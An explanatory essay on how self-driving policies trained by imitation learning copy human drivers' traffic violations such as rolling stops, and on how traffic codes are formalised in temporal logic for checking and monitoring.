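# Learning to Drive from Human Drivers: Imitation, Habitual Violations and the Written Traffic Code

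## How a car learns to drive from people, and what the traffic code asks

Automated cars run on software that uses what the car senses to control its steering and speed. Developers once wrote most of this software by hand, but they increasingly train it on recordings of human drivers. Human drivers break traffic law every day, mostly in small ways such as rolling through stop signs, driving somewhat over the speed limit and following the car ahead too closely. A car that learns from them may pick up the same habits.

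Under section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver who comes to a stop sign "shall stop" at the limit line, or before the near crosswalk if there is no line, or at the entrance to the intersecting roadway if there is no crosswalk either. The section has no exception for an empty road, such as a four-way stop in a suburb early on a Sunday. It doesn't define a stop, but Shouse Law Group, a law firm, reads it as requiring a complete one, so a driver who slows to 3 mph and rolls through commits a violation even when there is no traffic.

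Many drivers make rolling stops, slowing down at a stop sign but passing it without stopping completely. An automated car can halt at the sign, as the code requires, or roll through at walking pace, as the drivers in its training data may well have done. The choice hardly matters when the junction is empty, but it matters more when another car is close behind or a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb.

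### The training loop

A driving policy is the function that turns sensor readings into a driving decision. Its output can be direct commands (steering, throttle, brake) or a planned path, typically a series of points for the car to reach over the next few seconds. A demonstration is a recording of what a human driver saw and did, and imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce demonstrations. In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour cloning, the simplest and most widely used form of imitation learning, as learning from pairs of a situation and the action the driver took in it.

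First, a person drives while the car records. The policy then receives one of the recorded situations and predicts an action. A program measures the gap between that prediction and what the driver did. Finally, the program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, in the direction that would have narrowed the gap. The last three steps repeat over the whole collection of recordings, usually many times.

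This loop makes no use of traffic law. If the driver passed the stop sign at 3 mph, the training program counts 3 mph as correct and adjusts a policy that predicts a full stop toward that speed.

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) presented an early neural network for following roads, trained on simulated road images. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how the network later learned instead from a person driving a modified Chevy van. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five intermediate units, and produced activity across thirty output units that ranged from sharp left to sharp right. It was trained to match the direction in which the person was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of training at roughly 4 mph, the network could steer the van by itself at up to 20 mph, including on stretches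 of road that were not in its training.

Pomerleau ran into two difficulties with human teachers. First, a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network how to get back there. He therefore made fourteen copies of each image in software, each shifted sideways, and corrected the steering direction for each copy. Second, drivers make momentary steering errors, which entered the data as though they were correct. The network could not learn these errors, so they tended to stay in its store of 200 examples. He replaced some of the stored examples at random to stop the errors from piling up.

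That works for lapses but not for habits. A driver who rolls through every stop sign leaves a regular pattern in the data, and networks learn regular patterns most easily. ALVINN never faced this problem because it only steered, and its runs, up to half a mile long, finished at the end of the road or at a difficult intersection. Pomerleau planned to leave decisions such as which way to turn, or when to stop at a destination, to separate modules with a map and explicit knowledge.

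### From hand-written planners to language models

For a long time, most automated cars used a chain of separate components. One detected objects, the next predicted how they would move, and a third planned a path. Programmers can write a rule for stop signs directly into the planner, for instance that the planned speed must be zero at the line. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the usual criticisms of this design: hand-written rules often fail in rare or complicated situations, and detection errors carry through to every later component.

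At the other end of the range, a single end-to-end network turns sensor input into driving actions. Hu and colleagues trace the development of these networks from ALVINN through ChauffeurNet, another early system that learned by behaviour cloning, to the larger networks of recent years. Developers can also train them without imitation. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) contrasts imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes and needs no human driving data. In principle, a developer could reward the car for coming to a full stop.

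The newest models of this kind are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are built on a language model and take in images and text to produce driving actions. NVIDIA (2026) offers an open family of them, Alpamayo, and advertises that the model produces a readable causal explanation along with its driving. The carmaker XPENG (2026) announced a third generation of its VLA architecture in November 2026.

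Much current work lies between the two ends. Hu and colleagues describe dual-system designs, in which a language model reasons slowly and a separate planner turns its guidance into motion. These designs leave room to enforce safety constraints. Waymo (2026), which operates robotaxis, uses a similar split between rapid sensor fusion for real-time control and a vision-language model for slower reasoning. According to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート*, Nikkei Business's (2026) Japanese report on an industry summit, Nvidia's in-car design runs a classical stack and a reasoning stack side by side. Each generates a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates the paths and selects one. Whether the pure end-to-end approach is safe enough is disputed. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing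 reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate.

For traffic law, the practical difference is where a developer can put a rule. In a hand-written planner, the rule goes into the program. In an end-to-end network, the developer can impose it only indirectly, through the choice of demonstrations, a reward, or perhaps a written instruction if the model accepts text. In a mixed design, the developer can add a final check that rejects any path that crosses the stop line without first stopping, though a given mixed design may not include such a check.

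With driver assistance, a human must supervise the car and remains responsible for its driving, while an automated driving system drives without supervision. The same network could be used for either, so its architecture alone does not determine who is responsible for a rolling stop.

### Code, advice and custom

People use "the rules of the road" to mean several things that differ in force. The traffic code is a jurisdiction's binding written law. A driver's handbook repeats parts of that law and adds advice. Custom is what drivers in a place do and expect of each other.

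The traffic code can differ considerably from official driving advice, as it does on following distance. The *California Driver's Handbook*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, tells drivers to use the three-second rule, which means passing a fixed point at least three seconds after the vehicle ahead has passed it. At 65 mph, that is a gap of about 286 feet. The three-second rule is advice, though many people take it for the law. The binding rule, section 21703 of the California Vehicle Code, gives no number. It forbids following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent", with due regard for speed, traffic and the condition of the roadway. A driver who stays only two seconds behind the next car is therefore not following the handbook, but may still be within the law.

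Section 21704 of the California Vehicle Code sets a minimum distance of 300 feet between vehicles that are subject to special speed restrictions, outside business and residence districts and on roads with a single lane in the direction of travel. A programmer can copy that rule into software almost word for word. To program section 21703, somebody has to decide what "reasonable and prudent" means in metres or seconds, because the legislature didn't set a figure. Anyone who counts a car's violations of that section also has to choose a threshold, and a count that uses three seconds measures how often the car departs from advice, not how often it breaks the law.

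What drivers customarily do at stop signs differs from what the traffic code requires. Johannes Feest, a researcher at Berkeley, used this gap as his test case in *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), which starts from the sociologist William Graham Sumner's view that legislation grows out of a society's mores and has to conform to them. The California provision does not fit that view well. The 1966 wording that Feest quotes has "shall stop" at the limit line, and that command remains in the present text after sixty years of rolling stops. Enforcement may have adapted instead. Feest reports that Berkeley drivers received citations for 22,158 moving violations in 1966, of which 617, or under 3%, were stop-sign violations. That figure cannot show how many drivers rolled through, since it would be just as low if nearly everyone stopped or if the police seldom enforced the rule.

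Recordings of drivers show how people customarily drive, so they reflect the traffic code and the handbook's advice only to the extent that drivers follow them.

### Where a violation comes from

Suppose an automated car passes a stop sign at 3 mph. Three quite different histories could lie behind this.

A rolling stop could be a copied violation, meaning that the policy rolls because drivers in its training data did. In that case the training worked as intended, and more data from the same drivers would only reinforce the habit. The developer has to change what the policy learns, for example by removing the rolling stops from the recordings, correcting the speeds in them, or adding a penalty for crossing the stop line without stopping.

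The breach could be a learning failure, meaning that the policy broke the rule although the drivers in its data obeyed it. Perhaps a branch half covered the sign and the recordings held too few signs like it. Pomerleau's centred driver is a clearer example. A policy trained only on people who stay in lane has no examples of steering back after a small drift, so it may cross the centre line even though none of those people did. Better or more varied data can help with such failures, as Pomerleau's shifted images did.

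The breach could also be a design choice that the developer deliberately programmed or permitted. An engineer might write a setting that lets the car roll at low speed when its sensors detect nobody nearby. Tesla's 2022 recall concerned a function of this sort. The company or a regulator can reverse such a decision without retraining the car.

All of these look the same to someone watching from the pavement. Telling them apart requires access to the training data, to see how often the recorded drivers stopped, and to the program, to see whether anyone wrote an exception. Outsiders seldom have either. The categories can also overlap. A developer who knows that the recordings contain many rolling stops and leaves them in has made a decision too, even though no line of the program permits the behaviour. Whoever is to blame, it is still most useful to call this a copied violation, because the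 fix depends on how the car acquired the behaviour.

### Safety and predictability

Arguments over whether a car should follow the traffic code or drive like the cars around it tend to confuse safety with predictability. Safety here means how often a car crashes over a given distance and how severe the crashes are. Predictability means whether other road users can correctly anticipate what the car will do next.

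Predictable driving is often safe, since many crashes begin with a wrong guess about what somebody else will do. But a car that always follows half a second behind the one in front is dangerous, even though it is easy to predict. And a car that creeps up to every junction, hesitates and brakes for shadows may hardly ever hit anything, while the people around it keep guessing wrong about what it will do.

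Neither quantity is the same as legality. If the automated car makes the full stop that section 22450 requires at the stop sign, it acts lawfully but surprises a driver behind who expects it to roll, and who may run into it. A pedestrian waiting at the near crosswalk, however, may count on the stop and be surprised if the car rolls. Predictability therefore depends on who is predicting, and on whether that person goes by the code or by custom. Even the California handbook allows for violations, telling drivers to look both ways at intersections where the other traffic has a red light or a stop sign.

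The comparison also depends on how severe the crashes are. If full stops caused a few more low-speed rear-end collisions but prevented a few collisions with pedestrians, the number of crashes could rise while the total harm fell.

### The question and the evidence for it

No single kind of study can answer all three questions: what a car learns from drivers who habitually break the rules, what strict obedience to the written code would require of it, and how each would affect safety and predictability.

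The theory of imitation predicts which habits a policy should copy, and under what assumptions. Researchers have also tried to write traffic law in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time such as "be stationary before crossing the line". These attempts show which rules a computer can check and which need a human judgement first. Researchers study the habits themselves through roadside observation and naturalistic driving studies, which record volunteers' everyday driving with instruments in their own cars.

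Trained policies are tested in two ways, and results from one do not carry over to the other. An open-loop test compares the policy's plan with a recording, and the plan has no effect on what happens next. The truck company Einride has agreed with Nvidia to run a trial that is close to an open-loop test. According to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*, Alpamayo will first run in "shadow mode", without control of the vehicle, so that the companies can compare its decisions with those of Einride's own software and human driver. The drawback is that if the human rolls through a stop sign, a model that would have stopped is counted as disagreeing. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, in simulation or on a road, and its actions affect what happens next. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator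 of this kind and a "Critic" that evaluates the driving, though Waymo builds both on the same underlying model as the driver they are meant to test.

The most direct evidence on safety is the record of recalls, investigations, violations and crashes involving automated cars already on public roads, but it often gives little indication of why a car did what it did. Assessing predictability requires studies of other people on the road, such as drivers behind an automated car and pedestrians in front of it. Legal texts determine whether a car may ever depart from the traffic code, for instance to get around a lorry blocking its lane.

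## What imitation copies from drivers and what it fails to learn

During training, the loss function measures the gap between the policy's prediction and what the driver did. It matters most where drivers act differently in the same situation, because no single prediction can match them all.

For behaviour cloning, the loss is an average over all the recorded examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ, θ), aᵢ)

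Here θ stands for the network's weights, N for the number of examples, sᵢ for the situation in example i and aᵢ for what the driver did in it. π(sᵢ, θ) is the policy's prediction, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between that prediction and aᵢ. According to Rahmani and colleagues, the typical penalty is squared error for continuous quantities such as speed, and cross-entropy for a choice among fixed options. Cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave the option the driver took. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) shows that minimising it means finding the weights under which the recorded driving is most probable. Some developers use absolute error instead, as Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did for the car's speed in *ChauffeurNet* (2018).

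### An invented stop sign

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 drivers approach a stop sign, where 300 stop and the other 700 roll across the line at 5 mph. If nothing in the recorded situation distinguishes the two groups, the policy has to treat all 1,000 approaches alike.

| Predicted speed at the line | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 mph | 5.25 | 2.1 |
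| 5 mph | 7.5 | 1.5 |

With squared error, the best prediction is the mean, 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 mph, although none of the 1,000 drivers crossed the line at that speed. Predicting a full stop, the only lawful option, gives more than three times the error of predicting the mean. With absolute error, the best prediction is the median, which stays at 5 mph until the drivers who stop become the majority.

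With cross-entropy, the policy instead learns a probability for each option, here 30% for stopping and 70% for rolling. The developer then decides how the car chooses. A car that draws at random according to those probabilities stops on 30% of its visits, while one that always takes the most likely option never stops. The network is the same in both cases, so the training data alone don't determine how often the car breaks the rule. ChauffeurNet took the most likely position at each step, though Bansal and colleagues point out that sampling would produce a range of speed profiles. Random draws copy the drivers most faithfully as a group, but they make it harder for the driver behind to predict whether the car will stop.

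Real policies usually have more information. If drivers mostly stop for crossing traffic but roll through when the junction is empty, and the sensors can detect the difference, the policy can learn a separate behavior for each case. The same arithmetic then applies within each case.

A developer who wants more stops can give each recorded stop a weight w, as if it had been recorded w times. Stops then make up 0.3w / (0.3w + 0.7) of the total. For a policy that draws at random to stop 99% of the time, 0.3w has to be 99 times 0.7, so w is 231. If only 3% of the drivers had stopped instead of 30%, w would be 3,201. With weights that large, a handful of misleading recordings, such as drivers stopping at the line to let a passenger out, can noticeably change how the car drives. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) caps its weights on rare braking and acceleration at 15, which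 here would bring the stops to about 87%. A policy that always takes the most likely option only needs w to exceed 2.33 to switch from never stopping to always stopping.

### What the recorded action leaves out

A driver who rolls through a stop sign may also look left and right, judge that the road is clear and keep a foot over the brake, ready to stop. The recorded action contains only the outcome, either as steering, throttle and brake values or as a series of positions. A driver who checked the road and one who was looking at a phone therefore provide the same training target if both crossed at 5 mph.

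The policy might still learn to roll only when the way is clear, by learning how the approaches where drivers rolled differed from those where they stopped. To do so, it needs input that includes what the drivers were looking at, and enough examples of drivers who saw something coming and stopped.

ChauffeurNet shows how the first condition can fail. Its input reached 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side, which Bansal and colleagues say limited its ability to merge at T-junctions. A car on the crossing road at 40 mph covers 40 metres in about 2.2 seconds. Suppose one driver sees such a car 80 metres away and stops for it, while another sees an empty road and rolls. The network's input is the same in both cases, so the network has to respond the same way. It could then make a rolling stop without the check for traffic that made it tolerable when a person did it.

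Imitation learning theory usually assumes that the demonstrator is an expert. That assumption matters for driving because, as Santana notes, even perfect imitation can lead to poor driving when the demonstrators overshoot turns, hesitate or react late.

### Compounding error

A learned policy's failures can start with a small drift, like the one Pomerleau's shifted images were meant to correct. The drift takes the policy into situations where it has fewer training examples, so its next error is likely to be larger.

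In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result, which in words is:

J(policy) ≤ J(driver) + T²ε

J is the total cost of a drive with T decisions, each of which has a cost between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the policy acts differently from the driver in situations the driver met. The bound contains T² because the first mistake can happen at any of the T decisions and can spoil up to T decisions. At 20 decisions a second, a minute of driving has 1,200 decisions. If ε is one in 10,000, mistakes that didn't lead to further mistakes would add 0.12 to the cost per minute on average, whereas the bound allows an increase of up to 144. The bound describes the worst case, but in some problems the added cost does grow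 quadratically with T.

The cost can be any measure that fits the scale, such as 1 for every moment the car is breaking the traffic code. J(driver) then measures the drivers' own violations, which the policy copies, and T²ε is the allowance for learning failures. If the policy imitates perfectly, ε is zero and the car breaks the code as often as its drivers do.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. After ordinary training, the policy drives while a program records the situations the policy gets into. An expert then supplies the action they would have taken in each situation. The developer adds these examples to the training data, retrains the policy on all of it, and repeats the process.

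Under certain assumptions, DAgger replaces the quadratic term with one close to uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. The value of u is small if the expert can recover quickly from any wrong action, as after a slight drift in an empty lane, but much larger if a wrong action can put the car in front of a lorry.

DAgger was tested in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. A person demonstrated the steering while the kart moved at a fixed speed. More demonstration laps didn't help ordinary imitation, because most laps were alike and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off.

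To collect such examples on a road, the half-trained policy would have to drive into trouble, so it is safer to collect them in simulation. DAgger also does not correct the expert's own habits. If the person labelling the new situations would roll through the stop sign, they will label rolling through as the correct action, and J(driver) will not change.

Another way to limit compounding error is action chunking, in which a policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before predicting again. For smooth, deterministic systems, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states reduces compounding error. A policy that recomputes its action at every step from older states gets the same benefit. However, city traffic is not deterministic, and a car that acts on older information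 reacts later to a pedestrian.

### Causal confusion

Information about the past can also make a policy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks trained on the same recordings. One gets the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same view with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded braking well, but on the road the first network brakes only when the light is already on, because it learned to treat an effect of braking as the cause.

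Held-out recordings don't reveal this error, because the light and the braking occur together in all of them. To test for it, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in several standard control tasks and Atari games. All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

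A driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V compared a policy that saw the car's recent positions with one that didn't. The policy that saw them predicted the recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But it drove only about half as far, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. Both collision figures had a wide spread.

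Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given its own past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only when that motion shows the car already slowing down. In the recordings, the human driver has begun to brake. When the network drives, no human has started braking, so a network that learned this pattern would not stop. This could happen even if every driver in the data had made a full stop, so training on better-behaved drivers would not prevent the problem.

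ChauffeurNet's designers hid the past positions in half of the training examples so that the network had to find other cues. De Haan and colleagues offer a more general remedy. They train one network to handle all 2ⁿ combinations of n possible causes, then find the right combination by querying an expert or letting candidate policies act. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on the previous action, which is usually what misleads a policy that is given a history, and its method doesn't need the policy to act during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead vary the system's starting state to find out which inputs to hide. They applied this to CartPole and Reacher, two small control problems that are much simpler than driving through a street junction.

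### ChauffeurNet's 60 days of driving

ChauffeurNet, a network developed at Waymo, was an early test of whether a very large number of demonstrations would be enough. It received a top-down drawing of the scene, showing the route, lanes, stop signs, traffic lights, speed limits and other road users, and predicted the car's positions over the next two seconds. It learned from nearly 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving, but Bansal and colleagues concluded that pure imitation was still not sufficient.

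They therefore added to it in stages. They moved the middle of some recorded paths by up to half a metre, turned the car by up to 60 degrees and drew a smooth path back, much as Pomerleau had done with shifted images. They also added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In the final version, they ignored the human's path in a random half of the training examples and used only the other losses.

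In 20 closed-loop simulation tests that started the car off-centre on the approach to a curve, the plain imitator never recovered, while the final version always did. The final version hit a parked car in 10% of tests, compared with about half for every other version. But it was no better behind a very slow car, where it sometimes tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road.

All the versions, including the plain imitator, stopped for signs in 20 simple scenarios. The team also ran the final version with and without stop signs in the drawing, and it behaved correctly each time. Because this test included scenes without the sign, it is good evidence that the sign itself triggered the stop.

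In the open-loop test on 10,000 recorded examples, the plain imitator's planned positions were closer to the human's than the final version's were, even though the plain imitator drove much worse. A developer who chose between the two by their fit to recorded driving would therefore have chosen the plain imitator.

None of the added penalties applied to running a stop sign or speeding, so they would not have trained the network out of these habits if the drivers had them. Bansal and colleagues suggested restricting the positions the network could choose while driving so that its path would strictly obey legal limits such as the speed limit. This would prevent copied speeding without changing what the network had learned.

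### Rare moments and missing demonstrations

Most driving is lane-keeping at a nearly constant speed. Because the training loss is averaged over examples, small improvements in lane-keeping can lower it more than learning to stop at a red light does. In the driving logs used by Sudhakar and colleagues, hard braking made up about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from rest about 2.8%. Their baseline policy planned a path across the stop line at a red light in 7.3% of the eligible cases where the human had stayed behind it. These cases count as learning failures because the policy departed from what the human did.

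How often a policy trained by imitation breaks the traffic code varies greatly from rule to rule. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports that such a policy broke the UK Highway Code's safe-speed rule 2–3% of the time and its rule on the hierarchy of road users nearly 100% of the time. Demonstrations constantly show drivers keeping to a sensible speed, while slowing as a precaution for a more vulnerable road user depends on recognising particular circumstances.

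In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) studied the coverage of demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. The autopilot chooses a direction at random at each junction, so a program listed the possible starting points and worked out which turns each one allowed. It then recorded 30-second drives at a target speed of 18 mph, keeping a drive only if the car had made a feasible manoeuvre that the collection still needed. Each drive began up to 25 centimetres off-centre and up to 3 degrees off in heading.

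Kieto cut the 448 recordings into 236,882 overlapping windows of five frames, equivalent to about 3.3 hours of driving. The program had balanced the manoeuvres, but 89% of the windows showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second drive approaching or leaving the junction. Only 2% of the windows contained any braking. The released version of the policy had almost twice as much error on right turns as on straight driving.

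The policy then drove for hours without a collision, on the training routes and on others. An hour is 72,000 decisions, so Kieto's observation illustrates that the quadratic bound describes a worst case. However, the roads were empty, so a small error was unlikely to become a serious one. The policy also received lane positions from the simulator's map, and Kieto kept no log of completed routes or infractions. Kieto also saw the car return to the road after large deviations, but didn't test how reliably it did so.

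The autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs while recording demonstrations, so the policy could be excellent at following lanes even though none of its demonstrations included stopping at a sign. If the policy ran a stop sign, it would be copying a violation, even though the demonstrator was a program.

### Deleting the violations

An obvious remedy for copied violations is to delete them from the training data. In the invented example, the developer would remove the 700 rolling stops and keep the 300 full ones. The weight of 231 would then be unnecessary, because the mean, median and most likely speeds would all be zero, and a policy that draws its speed at random would stop every time.

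A program has to find violations before it can delete them. It can check for zero speed before the stop line if the recordings are precise enough. Following distance is harder to check because the program needs a threshold, and California's rule doesn't give one.

The larger difficulty is that the remaining drives may differ from the deleted ones in other ways. Suppose that the same 300 stops were made up of 240 in the 400 approaches with crossing traffic and 60 in the 600 approaches to an empty junction. Deletion then cuts the examples of an empty junction from 600 to 60, or from 60% of the recordings to 20%, and in most of the remaining examples the stop sign and crossing traffic appear together. The policy may learn that traffic is the reason to stop, which is a form of causal confusion, and drive straight through an empty junction even though the filter removed every example of that violation.

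The developer can correct for this bias by counting each of the 60 stops at an empty junction six times, which restores the original proportions but adds no new examples. Other biases are harder to correct because the recordings may not show them. People who always stop may also drive more slowly or leave longer gaps, in which case the policy learns those habits too.

Deleting violations may also remove examples of skills that the car needs. A driver who crosses the centre line to get around a stopped lorry breaks some rules if they are read literally, but also shows how to pass safely. Kieto's filter had a similar side effect, though it was unrelated to traffic law. It removed windows that mixed turning and straight driving, including some moments when the car entered a turn.

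Instead of deleting a rolling stop, the developer could change the recorded speeds so that the car stops at the line. This keeps the empty junctions in the data, but the rest of the recording no longer matches the edited speeds, because the other road users were reacting to a car that rolled and might have behaved differently after a full stop.

Filtering out violations can't fix learning failures, where the policy errs even though the driver did nothing wrong. If a human stays behind the line at a red light and the policy's path crosses it, the data contains no violation to delete. Filtering also doesn't show the policy how to recover from its own mistakes, or prevent it from treating earlier braking as the reason to stop. In Ross and Bagnell's bound, removing violations lowers J(driver), but it also leaves fewer examples to learn from, which can raise ε.

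## Turning the traffic code into rules a computer can check

A program that removes rolling stops from training data, or rejects a planned path across a stop line, needs a precise test for a violation. Researchers usually write such tests in temporal logic. They start with predicates, which are statements about the car and its surroundings that are true or false at a given moment, and connect them with operators such as "always", "until" and "at least once in the past".

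Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the order of events but not how long they last. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits, so a rule can require a driver to signal for three seconds before overtaking. Signal temporal logic (STL) also gives the margin by which a path keeps or breaks a rule. A planner can try to improve that margin, and a developer can use it as a reward in training.

### Writing the stop-sign rule

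Rule 171 of the UK Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases this informally: where there is a stop sign, the car should always stop at the junction until there is a safe gap. A word-for-word translation of that sentence into a formula would not always require the car to stop, because "A until B" is usually defined as already true if B holds at the start. A car that reached an empty junction would have its safe gap at once, so it would satisfy the formula without stopping. The formula therefore needs separate conditions for the stop and the gap.

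Five predicates are enough for a simple version:

| Predicate | True when | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| sign | a stop sign controls the car's approach | none |
| cross | the line is ahead of the car now but not at the next time step | none |
| at_line | the car's front is no more than d metres short of the line | d |
| standing | the car's speed is no higher than v | v |
| clear | the crossing traffic leaves a large enough gap | g |

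The definition of crossing comes from a set of formalised rules that Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) compiled in *TR2MTL*. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) defines the gap in terms of space instead of seconds. A gap exists when the car has not yet reached the junction, the road between the car and the junction is free, and the junction itself has a free stretch large enough for the car.

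The formula grows from the inside out. "at_line ∧ standing" means that the car is stationary at the line, where ∧ stands for "and". Putting O[0,10] in front means that this was true at least once in the past ten seconds. An arrow, for "if … then", ties this to the moment of crossing, and G, for "always", applies the whole condition to every moment of the drive:

G( (sign ∧ cross) → ( O[0,10](at_line ∧ standing) ∧ clear ) )

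When a car crosses the line at 3 mph, the program checks the previous ten seconds. If the car never stopped at the line in that time, the program reports a violation. A driver who stops a metre past the line also fails, because the car crossed before it stopped. The ten-second limit prevents an earlier stop from counting again after the car has driven round the block. California's section 22450 covers only the stop, so a programmer working from that section would leave the "clear" condition out of this rule and take it from the rules on right of way.

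### Which speed counts as zero

Section 22450 gives no value for d or v. Setting v to exactly zero could miss real stops, even though it looks like the most faithful choice, because a sensor may report 0.2 mph for a car that is not moving. A threshold of 0.2 mph could still miss brief stops. If a driver brakes to zero at 2 metres per second squared and immediately pulls away at the same rate, the car's speed is below 0.2 mph for only about a tenth of a second, so a recorder that takes five readings a second would miss roughly half of such stops. With a threshold of 0.5 mph, it would catch them all.

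A higher threshold, however, also acquits drivers who never stopped. In this invented example, a camera measures the lowest speed that each of 1,000 drivers reaches just before the line:

| Lowest speed | Drivers | Violators if v is the top of this band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mph | 120 | 880 |
| above 0, up to 0.5 mph | 130 | 750 |
| above 0.5, up to 1 mph | 90 | 660 |
| above 1, up to 3 mph | 260 | 400 |
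| above 3, up to 5 mph | 250 | 150 |
| above 5 mph | 150 | – |

The same 1,000 drivers have a violation rate of 88% or 15%, depending on v, the speed below which a car counts as stopped. The choice of v also affects what a car learns. If a developer filters training data with v at 3 mph, 600 recordings remain, and in 350 of them the car never slows to 0.5 mph. A policy trained on the filtered data could still learn to roll instead of stopping, and it would pass the developer's test if that test used the same v.

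The distance d also affects which drivers count as violators. The second car in a queue may stop six or seven metres short of the line and then follow the first car across without stopping again. This is a violation if d is 2 metres, but if d is 8 metres, the earlier halt counts as the stop.

### Rules for motorways and junctions

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, developed a procedure for turning legal text into formulas and applied it to German dual carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which describes when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which describes what the driver must do. They searched the German traffic regulations for exceptions and added the negation of each exception to the premise. Finally, they broke both parts down into predicates.

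German law forbids passing on the right, for example, but makes exceptions for acceleration lanes, lanes that diverge from the main carriageway, dense traffic, and built-up areas other than motorways. The formula's premise therefore requires that none of these exceptions applies. Esterle and colleagues also had to define "dense" traffic, and chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

They then checked recordings of merging traffic in Germany and China against six formalised rules. The zipper-merge rule requires cars from two lanes to take turns where one lane ends. About 1% of vehicles in the German recordings and more than 2% in the Chinese recordings broke it. Drivers were closer to the car in front than the formula allowed about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. Roughly one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind. The rules were German in both cases,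 so the Chinese figures do not measure how often drivers broke Chinese law.

The number of safe-distance violations also depends on the assumed reaction time. Esterle and colleagues found many more violations than an earlier study had, and attributed the difference to including a reaction time, which they set at one second. For two cars with equal brakes travelling at 100 km/h, that second adds about 28 metres to the required gap.

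The recordings also helped them find errors in their predicates. They write that a violation rate close to 100% would probably indicate a mistake in the formula. This check is sensible for rules that most drivers follow, but it could mislead a programmer when a rule is widely broken. If nearly every driver rolls through a stop sign, raising v until the violation rate looks plausible would make the encoded rule allow rolling through.

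*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, draws on German regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. According to a 2025 survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Maierhofer's team worked with legal experts and used the German rule of thumb that the gap to the vehicle ahead, in metres, should be half the speed in km/h. The gap is 50 metres at 100 km/h and lasts 1.8 seconds at any speed, less than the three seconds in the California handbook.

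Junctions need more predicates, because the right of way depends on what controls the junction. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, again working from German law, covered junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and checked their formulas on recorded traffic.

### Monitoring a car as it drives

Some rules are harder to check in a moving car than in a finished recording, because the monitor has to assess a manoeuvre before it ends. When a car starts to move right, for instance, the monitor can't yet distinguish a simple lane change from the start of an overtake on the wrong side. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds of monitor. The first uses only what has already happened. The second also uses the car's own plan, so it can warn of a violation before the car commits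 it. The third adds predictions of what other road users will do, which gives the most warning but makes the results as unstable as the predictions.

Two years later, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented a monitor in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*. They chose to use only what has already happened because they wanted a record that governments could rely on, as well as warnings for the car's software. A trigger condition first determines which articles of Chinese traffic law apply at a given moment, and the monitor evaluates only those. In a commercial vehicle on a test track, each check took about 1.3 milliseconds.

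Yu and colleagues used the numbers in the law where it gave them, and derived thresholds from recordings of Chinese drivers where it was vague. For example, one article forbids driving on the line between lanes, but a car has to cross that line to change lanes. They set a limit of six seconds on the line because 99% of the recorded lane changes took no longer than that to cross it.

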